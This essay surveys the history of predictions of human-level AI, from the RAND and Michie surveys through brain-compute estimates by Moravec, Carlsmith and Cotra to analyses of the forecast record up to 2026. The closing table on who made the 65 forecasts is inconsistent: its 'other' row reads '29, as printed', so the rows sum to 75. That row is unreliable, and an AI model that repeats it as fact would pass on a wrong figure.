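The question about IQ tests is the closest to one about human-level machines. Gordon and Helmer first asked the panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter answered "never". They then replaced this with the narrower question about test scores. In the third round the median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they explained that the machine only had to answer printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. The median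 moved to 1990, and the range of the middle half shrank from 40 years to 16.

This agreement is not very impressive. The clearer question explains some of it, and people may also have moved towards the group's answer without learning anything new. The panel also kept changing. The automation questionnaires drew 10, 10, 15 and 19 replies in the four rounds, and Gordon and Helmer's percentages imply that 26 people took part in at least one round but only four answered every time. Across the whole study, the middle half of the answers usually spanned about as many years as there were from 1964 to the median, which would be about 26 years for an event 26 years away. The panel's agreement was unusually close by this standard, although nobody knew how to build the machine.

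An even chance by 1990 is also a weaker forecast than it looks. Respondents typically put the date of 90 per cent confidence 1.8 times as far away as the date of even chances, which here would be about 2011. Still, most of the panel expected the machine by 2000, which was too optimistic. The experts underestimated the speed of population growth, however. Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that they expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, about 80 years too late.

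### Michie's survey of 1972

The earliest known survey of AI researchers about human-level machines dates from 1972, and Michie published it in *Nature* the following year. It asked British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results from a table that other researchers published later in 1973:

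| Time from 1972 | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Michie's article gives the number of people polled as 67, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* repeats this figure. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives 63 respondents without explaining the difference. Michie's is the better figure for the poll's size, but some people may have skipped this question. The published percentages don't exactly fit 67 or 63 answers, but they do fit 60 answers divided into 16, 19 and 25.

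The median respondent expected a human-level machine between 1992 and 2022. If the answers in that range were evenly spread, the median would be about 2014. The true median is uncertain because respondents apparently had only five options, and Grace suggests that someone who expected the machine in 35 years might have chosen 50 years. Either way, the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon had been in 1960, and Grace concludes that the respondents as a group were not especially optimistic.

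Many of the respondents nevertheless took the prospect of very capable machines seriously. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

AI Impacts notes that little is known about how the poll worked, or even whether Michie ran it. The poll's date is a bigger problem for judging the earlier optimism. By 1972 Simon's ten years had passed, the US government had stopped funding machine translation, and Minsky and Papert had published their book on the limits of perceptrons. The same people might have predicted human-level machines sooner if asked in 1960. Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for predicting progress, and offered the results only as samples of opinion.

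### Researchers who gave no date

Most early publications on artificial intelligence contain no prediction of when a human-level machine might arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that those who made no prediction may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky, because someone who expects a revolution has more reason to announce it than someone who expects slow progress. Grace likewise notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

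But an expert who published no forecast may still have been optimistic. Muehlhauser quotes no dated forecast that McCarthy published in the 1950s or 1960s, yet the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. McCarthy later became more cautious. In 1974 he thought nobody could estimate how long such a machine would take, because building it would require conceptual breakthroughs. In 1977 he guessed five to 500 years, and said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project".

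Concerns about funding could also lead researchers to exaggerate or to keep quiet. Patrick Winston, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled in 1982 that when funding was scarce, his field had become locked into ever greater exaggeration. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from the field and related industries met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and said it was "too early" to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that they were being disingenuous, partly because they feared for their funding.

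Judging from these sources, about a quarter of the experts probably shared the famous forecasters' short timescales. In Michie's survey, 27 per cent expected a human-level machine within 20 years. In the RAND study, about a quarter of the automation panel predicted the IQ machine within 20 years, but that is a lower standard than human level. Neither survey covers AI researchers in the late 1950s, when the proportion may have been higher.

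The optimists were hard to ignore because they included several of the field's leaders. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed them if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He made this guess knowing how things turned out, but the doubts he had in mind had already been published by 1965.

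## Later forecasts based on the brain's computing power

After the forecasts of the 1960s failed, few researchers gave dates for a human-level machine. The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computers to find the year when they would match it. Von Neumann had compared neurons with tubes and transistors in the 1950s without giving a date. By the 1970s, computing had been getting cheaper for long enough that forecasters could estimate the rate of progress, which they needed to calculate a date.

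### Neurons or synapses

The forecast date depends heavily on which of the brain's activities the forecaster counts. Schwartz (1988), in *The New Connectionism*, estimated the brain's computing power in two ways. He first assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each sending about 100 pulses a second, and counted each pulse as one binary digit, which gives 10¹³ digits a second. He then counted the operations inside each neuron. A neuron has about 10,000 synapses, and working out their combined effect 100 times a second takes roughly 10 million arithmetic operations. For the whole brain this comes to 10¹⁸ operations a second, 100,000 times the first figure.

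Schwartz did not turn these figures into dates, but doing so is easy. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach at most 10¹² operations a second within ten years. Suppose that one did so in 1998, and that computers then doubled in power every 18 months, which was Moravec's estimate of the pace in the 1980s. If one binary digit counts as one operation, the dates are:

| What the forecaster counts | Sum | Operations a second | Shortfall in 1998 | Years to close it | Date |
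|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 10¹¹ × 100 | 10¹³ | 10 times | 5 | 2003 |
| synapses | 10¹⁵ × 100 | 10¹⁷ | 100,000 times | 25 | 2023 |
| synapses, at ten operations per pulse | 10¹⁵ × 100 × 10 | 10¹⁸ | 1 million times | 30 | 2028 |

Someone who treats the neuron as a switch gets a date 20 to 25 years earlier than someone who counts synapses. Assuming that neurons fire once a second instead of 100 times moves every date ten years earlier. The dates move later if single neurons are as complex as some recent models suggest. Schwartz thought his own estimates were uncertain by a factor of about 100, which is equivalent to another ten years. The figure of 10¹⁸ is for imitating the brain neuron by neuron, and he pointed out that a far slower computer might be enough if someone discovered the logic behind the brain's activity.

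In the same issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Waltz (1988) used the high figure in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*. He worked for Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors. Waltz set a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers. That would buy five Connection Machines, with a combined power of about one four-millionth of the brain's. The US Defense Department's research agency was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power every ten years. At that rate, the gap would close in about 22 years, and Waltz put the date at 2012.

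Waltz expected memory to take slightly longer. He put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost $20 trillion at the prices of the time. The price had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate it would reach $20 million after thirty years, in 2017.

Waltz expected the hardware to be the easiest part of building a human-level machine. Understanding how the mind works, collecting the knowledge the machine needed and writing its software would probably take until well beyond 2017. Even then the machine might need twenty years to mature, as a person does, and the first attempt might fail. His hardware dates were too early if 10¹⁸ operations a second was the right target. No machine on the official list of the fastest supercomputers reached that speed until 2022, and the first to do so cost far more than $20 million.

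### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec was a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of pictures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls realising that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow even for that. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas.

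Moravec first estimated the brain's power by treating neurons as switches. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ binary digits a second. He rated the PDP-10 at a little under 10⁷ on the same scale and called the brain about a million times as powerful, although his figures give a ratio nearer to five million. He expected the gap to close in about ten years.

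In the 1980s he adopted a method that does not require a decision about what a neuron or a synapse is worth. It measures what a piece of nervous tissue accomplishes and asks how much computing a program needs to do the same job. He chose the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its work fairly well. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

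1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This was an improvement on counting switches, because Moravec was comparing two systems that do the same thing. The last step is much weaker because it assumes that the parts of the brain that reason and remember do as much computing per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec first scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold. The figure of 100 instructions also depends on how efficient the program is.

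Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it performed the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

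His dates changed more than his estimates of the brain:

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | When enough power would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| late 1970s | 10¹² | in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| mid-1980s | 10¹³ | about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

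The date moved by more than forty years. His estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold, but that accounts for only about seven doublings in computer power, or 14 years at the slowest pace he reported. Most of the change came from his assumptions about how much money would be spent on the machine. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the moon landings, and by the 1990s he was waiting for an ordinary personal computer to become powerful enough.

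Moravec had learned that falling prices do not always give researchers more computing power. Artificial intelligence laboratories used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The price of computing fell about as fast as the laboratories' spending per machine, so a typical program had roughly a million instructions per second available from 1960 to 1990.

Moravec's hardware forecasts have been good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had built a machine that fast for about $6 million. A graphics card that sold for about $2,000 in 2025 can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second. But nobody had a human-level machine in 2004 or 2010, and a graphics card alone does not provide one today.

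### Carlsmith's range

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) made a much more thorough estimate, consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, and compared four methods. The first adds up the computing done by the brain's cells. The second extends Moravec's approach, scaling up an artificial system that does the work of some part of the brain. The third is based on the energy the brain uses, and the fourth on how much information its parts exchange.

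The first method updates Schwartz's sum. Carlsmith took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 pulse a second, and 1 to 100 operations each time a pulse reaches a synapse:

lowest: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second

highest: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does. That is ten times Moravec's last estimate and a thousandth of Schwartz's highest. He added that the computer would also need the right software, which might be very hard to create. After three more decades of neuroscience, his range still spans a factor of 10,000, which is 20 years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months. He gave no date for a human-level machine.

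### Cotra's allowance for training

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, did forecast dates in 2020. She asked how much computing it takes to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Waltz had asked how much power a finished one needs. Training involves processing a huge number of examples, so the total computation can be far larger than what the trained program uses in a second.

If a program does 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and needs 10¹² examples that each last a second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹² = 10²⁸ operations. If the program has to work for a day before getting feedback on how well it did, each example lasts about 10⁵ seconds and the total rises to 10³³. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page on Moravec's forecasts, reports that Cotra estimated roughly this training requirement for a program of this size. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, 10³³ operations amount to three billion years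 of experience. Cotra thought machines would need so much because the learning methods of 2020 required far more examples than a person does.

Nobody knew how much computing was required, so Cotra combined several estimates, which she called biological anchors. The lowest was the computing a human brain does while growing up, and the highest was the computing done by all animals' nervous systems during evolution. She then forecast how quickly computers would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on them, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computing a task needs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI means systems that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

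Cotra's 2052 date now looks too late, and the main reason seems to be her forecast of training efficiency rather than the estimate of the brain's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares her assumptions with later data. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She based it mainly on one paper about image classification programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that because she thought narrow tasks were easier to improve, but later research found the fastest gains on the hardest tasks.

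Cotra's assumptions imply that effective computing, which counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently it is used, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so a target of 10³³ was ten billion times higher. At the slower rate, closing that gap takes 18 years, which gives a date of 2038. Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years. At the faster rate, closing the gap takes less than ten years, which gives a date of about 2030. John Crox also got 2030 when he put the newer figures into a revised version of Cotra's model.

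### Yudkowsky's objection

The most general criticism of these forecasts is that the brain's computing power is little help in predicting when anyone will discover how to build a mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case at length in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), partly as an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict thinking machines for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky argued that operations per second are no better a basis for a forecast, because the brain's figure reflects how evolution solved the problem, and a machine built differently might need far more or far less. The requirement also changes as people learn, since a better method might work on a much smaller computer than a crude one.

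McCarthy had raised a similar objection in 1976, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much computing power. Moravec had estimated that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each picture, and that a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operation. A PDP-10 could therefore process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, which is less than two days. McCarthy argued that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec could demonstrate a computer that had understood a picture after two days of computing. He noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

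Moravec's best answer is that fast computers help people find the method. His own program for steering a robot needed several minutes for each picture, so he had to wait hours to find out whether a change had helped. He could not try ideas that would make the program ten or a hundred times slower, although he was almost sure that some of them would work better. He compared this to early aviation, in which weak engines made flight extremely difficult and stronger ones let people learn from clumsy aeroplanes. McCarthy partly agreed, and wrote that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include a millionfold increase in power. Neural networks later supported Moravec's argument, because they needed a great deal of hardware before they worked well. But his argument only explains why more power should bring the date closer, not why people would find the method when computers match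 the brain, and they did not find it in 2004.

Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it did not assume a machine must work like a brain. They said it estimated when known methods would become affordable on a large enough scale, even if nobody found anything better. On this reading, 2052 is closer to a latest plausible date than to a best guess. Yudkowsky answered that people would keep looking for better methods and would probably find one first, so the estimate was bound to be too late. He expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

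Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has replaced the one Cotra studied. Progress has mostly come from larger computers and steadily better training, as she expected, and her model looks good once a few inputs are corrected. But Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late. The most important correction was to how quickly people improve their methods, which she could not have learned from measuring the brain.

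### Training computation in 2026

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that allow a more direct comparison. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

A person reaches the age of 30 after about 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying this by the brain's operations per second gives the computing that goes into a human upbringing, and the different estimates give these results:

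| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Operations in 30 years | Upbringings in 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Schwartz, synapses | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | a tenth |

By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, training a typical Claude model of 2026 took less than 100 times as much computing as a brain does while a person grows up, and perhaps only a few times as much. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

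Very capable machines arrived within a few powers of ten of the human figure. This looks like support for using the brain as a guide, because the computing power required could have been far lower or far higher. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s might be enough, and a PDP-10 running for a year carries out about 3 × 10¹³ instructions. Cotra took seriously the possibility that training would need as much computing as the whole of evolution, and she gave the human anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Her central figure of 10³³ operations fits much less well. Even if six years of better methods made each operation worth about 700 of those in 2020, 10²⁶ operations would still fall short of it by a factor of more than 10,000.

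The match may still be a coincidence. Carlsmith's range for the computation a brain performs during an upbringing runs from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3's training fell within that range in 2020, but the model was nowhere near human level. Any breakthrough between 2020 and 2026 would have counted as a match. The amount companies spend on training also depends on their budgets and the price of chips, which are unrelated to neurons.

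The amount of computing does not determine what a model can do, either. Kaplan compared models by how well they predict text after the first and largest stage of training, and by their scores on an index of general ability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. The difference came largely from further training in which the model tries problems and receives rewards for success. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both but scored only 137. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of prediction. Yudkowsky agreed, writing in a comment reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it.

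The computing needed for any given ability is also falling quickly. If methods keep improving threefold each year, training a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take about 10²⁴ by 2031, which is Carlsmith's central figure for an upbringing, and about 10²² by 2035. If the requirement falls below 10²⁴ without slowing, that would suggest the match in 2026 was mostly a coincidence of timing. A sharp slowdown near 10²⁴ would be better evidence that the brain is a useful guide to how much computing intelligence takes.

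## What the collected record of past forecasts shows

People often joke that human-level machines are always twenty years away. The best-known figures cited for this come from forecasts that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the collection in 2012 and concluded that forecasters favour dates 15 to 25 years ahead, that experts and non-experts make much the same forecasts, and that recent forecasts resemble those that have already failed. Later checks found a mistake behind the claim about experts and a flaw in the argument about failed forecasts. The collection is also a weak guide to the 1950s and 1960s because it has very few statements from those years.

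### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Wang and Potter found 257 statements about the future of AI, made between 1950 and 2012. They used a broad definition, so an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies counted as a prediction. Only 95 gave a date for a human-level machine, or something close enough to one. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) so that they could compare them.

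Few forecasters had named a year and given it a 50% chance, so Armstrong needed rules for handling the other forecasts. He set them out in *AI timeline prediction data* when he released the spreadsheet. The last column below shows the results of applying these rules to some early forecasts.

| What the forecaster gave | Year recorded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a range of dates | the midpoint, rounded down | Good's 1972 to 1988 becomes 1980 |
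| a year with a 50% chance | that year | the RAND panel's machine with an IQ above 150: 1990 |
| a survey of several experts | the median expert's answer | Michie's survey: 2022, if the middle answer counts as 50 years |
| a date for a machine below or above human level | that date, with no adjustment | Good's ultraintelligent machine: 1994 |

These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot to judgement. In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. Treating that as a deadline gives 2000, which was 35 years away, but treating it as a range gives a midpoint of 1982, which was 17 years away and inside the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala later reported. Armstrong had to make this kind of decision about phrases such as "within thirty years". The midpoint rule also gives odd results for very wide ranges. McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five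 to 500 years" was a way of saying that he didn't know, but the rule turns it into a forecast for 2229.

Armstrong was open about all this and encouraged readers to work out their own dates. The list includes his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as a non-expert forecast and said he no longer stood by it.

### The three findings

Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong's first account of the data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), puts the share at 40%, excluding the twelve forecasts of dates more than 75 years ahead. The usual explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check.

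Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little sign of this pattern. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

The second finding was that experts' forecasts resembled those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert forecasts, 34% put human-level machines 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the non-expert ones. The predicted dates were also about equally scattered. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, ignoring dates after 2100. Given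 this similarity and how much the experts disagreed with one another, their expertise doesn't seem to have helped.

The third finding concerned 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each forecast was made and its predicted date, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the charts for experts and non-experts. They thought recent forecasters were likely making the same errors as their predecessors.

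### A misread spreadsheet column

The finding about experts was a mistake, as both Armstrong and Sotala accepted. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It does have one for how the forecaster arrived at the date, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 forecasts are labelled "expert authority" and 33 are not, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

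The expert label seems to mean that an expert gave a date without explaining it, or that someone else relied on an expert. AI researchers who explained their dates, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, therefore ended up among the non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the disputed Minsky quotation in Life, was counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, were in both groups because they had explained some of their forecasts and not others. This overlap makes the similarity between the groups unsurprising.

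Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously misclassified, so the label does have something to do with expertise. But Armstrong and Sotala had mostly compared forecasts with stated reasons to forecasts without them. The two groups look similar, perhaps because people like Ray Kurzweil give much the same date whether or not they explain it.

Grace didn't have time to reclassify all 95 forecasts. She did have an edited version of the collection that sorted people into four groups. One consisted of researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who are trying directly to build a machine with broad human abilities. Armstrong used these groups to calculate new figures:

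| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| futurists | 47% | 20% |
| others | 13% | 50% |
| all | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and half of the people outside all three fields chose one more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except those outsiders.

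These percentages come from very small groups. They are consistent with 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others, which together give the 36% in the bottom row. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers had the same habits, a gap this large in this direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The cluster has also weakened, since 36% of the forecasts fell within a ten-year window in 2012 and the same share now takes about fifteen years. Part of that change comes from the editing and a different way of reading the forecasts.

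Even if the differences are real, they don't show that the experts were more accurate. People who expect a human-level machine soon have more reason to spend their careers building one, so the AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they entered the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection makes the median forecast about two decades earlier.

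### Why failed forecasts tend to be short

The argument about failed forecasts has a different problem. A forecast can only have failed if its date has passed, and short forecasts reach their dates first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people each predicted a human-level machine, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. In 2012 their forecasts would look like this:

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
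|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |
| 2010 | 2020, open | 2030, open | 2040, open |

Forecasts covering 10, 20 and 30 years each make up a third of the total. But of the six that failed, three covered 10 years, two covered 20 and one covered 30. The failed forecasts have shorter horizons on average, even though the forecasters behaved exactly the same way every decade.

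The two sets would match only if the forecasters had changed their behaviour. Suppose nine people instead of three made forecasts in 2010, with six looking 10 years ahead, three looking 20 and none looking 30. The complete set would then contain nine forecasts of 10 years, six of 20 and three of 30. These are the same proportions as among the failures, but only because the 2010 forecasts were much shorter than the earlier ones.

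AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this criticism with a similar example. The effect would be small if the forecasts had come in batches a century apart, because nearly all the old ones would have expired. In the actual collection, the typical horizon and the typical gap between forecasts were both around twenty years, so the effect is large. The similarity Armstrong and Sotala noticed therefore suggests, if anything, that old and new forecasts followed different patterns.

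I would not put much weight on that either, since there were only 15 failures and Armstrong and Sotala compared the charts by eye.

The 15 forecasts are among the 95, so the two charts are bound to look somewhat alike. Comparing old forecasts directly with new ones is a better test.

### The cleaned collection

AI Impacts edited the data before making that comparison, as *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't really about general intelligence. It also added some forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. The edited dataset contained 65 forecasts.

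Some of the original entries had a built-in bias towards early dates. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the collection recorded only Kurzweil's side as a forecast. It also had several forecasts of exactly 70 years, which AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* traces to a group that had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", with only the first answer recorded as a forecast. If the question had mentioned 40 years, the same people would have supplied forecasts of 40 years.

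AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The first is the earliest year by which a person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year at which it implies that such AI is more likely not to exist. This avoids using the midpoint rule, which can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. One drawback is that someone who says AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 gets a date of 3000.

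In the cleaned data, the correlation between the year of a forecast and the number of years it looked ahead is 0.13, so the year accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how far ahead forecasts looked. Forecasts from before and after 2000 also have similar distributions. The share of people expecting a human-level machine within any given number of years never differs by more than about 15 percentage points between the two groups, a gap that chance could easily produce.

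Most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of each other, so they provide little evidence about changes over half a century. That limits how far they can support the apparent pattern that forecasters always predict the same wait for human-level machines.

Even if forecasters kept predicting a human-level machine the same number of years ahead, that wouldn't prove they were ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks the machine has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year will give it even odds of arriving within 30 years. If it hasn't arrived after a decade and nothing else has changed that person's mind, they will still give it even odds of arriving within the next 30 years. This is a reasonable belief about something that depends on an unpredictable discovery, though it becomes less reasonable if the person is also learning how hard the problem is.

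The clearest change over time is between the six statements from before 1980 and the later ones. All six were for dates less than 30 years ahead, and the median for the whole collection is 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. Six statements above the median would have been just as striking, and counting both outcomes doubles the figure to about 3%. The calculation treats the six as independent, although the early researchers knew and influenced one another. Still, it suggests that the early public forecasts were unusually optimistic.

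### Michie's survey and later ones

The typical respondent in Michie's 1972 survey, however, was no more optimistic than people in later surveys. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) with figures for a more recent series from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 1992 to 2022 | 20 to 50 |
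| Bainbridge, 2005 | contributors to reports on new technologies | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50, 2006 | people at an AI conference | after 2056 | more than 50 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | people at an AGI conference | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | people at a conference on the effects of AGI | 2050 | 39 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI researchers | 2059 | 37 |
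| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts counted Michie's median as 50 years, the third longest of the eleven surveys it compared. If the answers were evenly spread, the true median would be about 42 years, and Michie's survey would probably still rank third. With a median of 35 years, it would rank near the middle.

The recent surveys fit badly with the joke that human-level machines are always twenty years away. If that were so, the expected date would move one year later every year, but between 2016 and 2024 it moved 19 years earlier, as researchers' median forecast fell from 45 years to 18. The 2024 median is inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, but forecasts shortened steadily while language models were improving, which looks more like a response to events than a habit of saying "twenty years".

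Comparisons across surveys are rough because the questions differ. Michie asked about a computing system with intelligence at adult human level, while the AI Impacts series sets a much higher standard, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, about 69 years, for the 2023 survey. A difference of ten or twenty years between Michie's respondents and later ones could easily come from the difference in questions.

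Surveys also tend to give later dates than public statements do. AI Impacts matched several surveys with statements by similar kinds of people and found a difference of roughly a decade. One likely reason is that optimists are keener to announce their views, but the way people collect forecasts may add to the difference. For example, ten people might write books about life in 2050, each expecting human-level machines in a different decade of the century. Those who expect the machines before 2050 will include them, and a collector will record their forecasts. The others will probably write about something else, so the collector will miss their later dates.

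### Who made the 65 forecasts

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 cleaned forecasts and found that about 70% of them came from three groups:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| the earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
| people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
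| other | 29, as printed |

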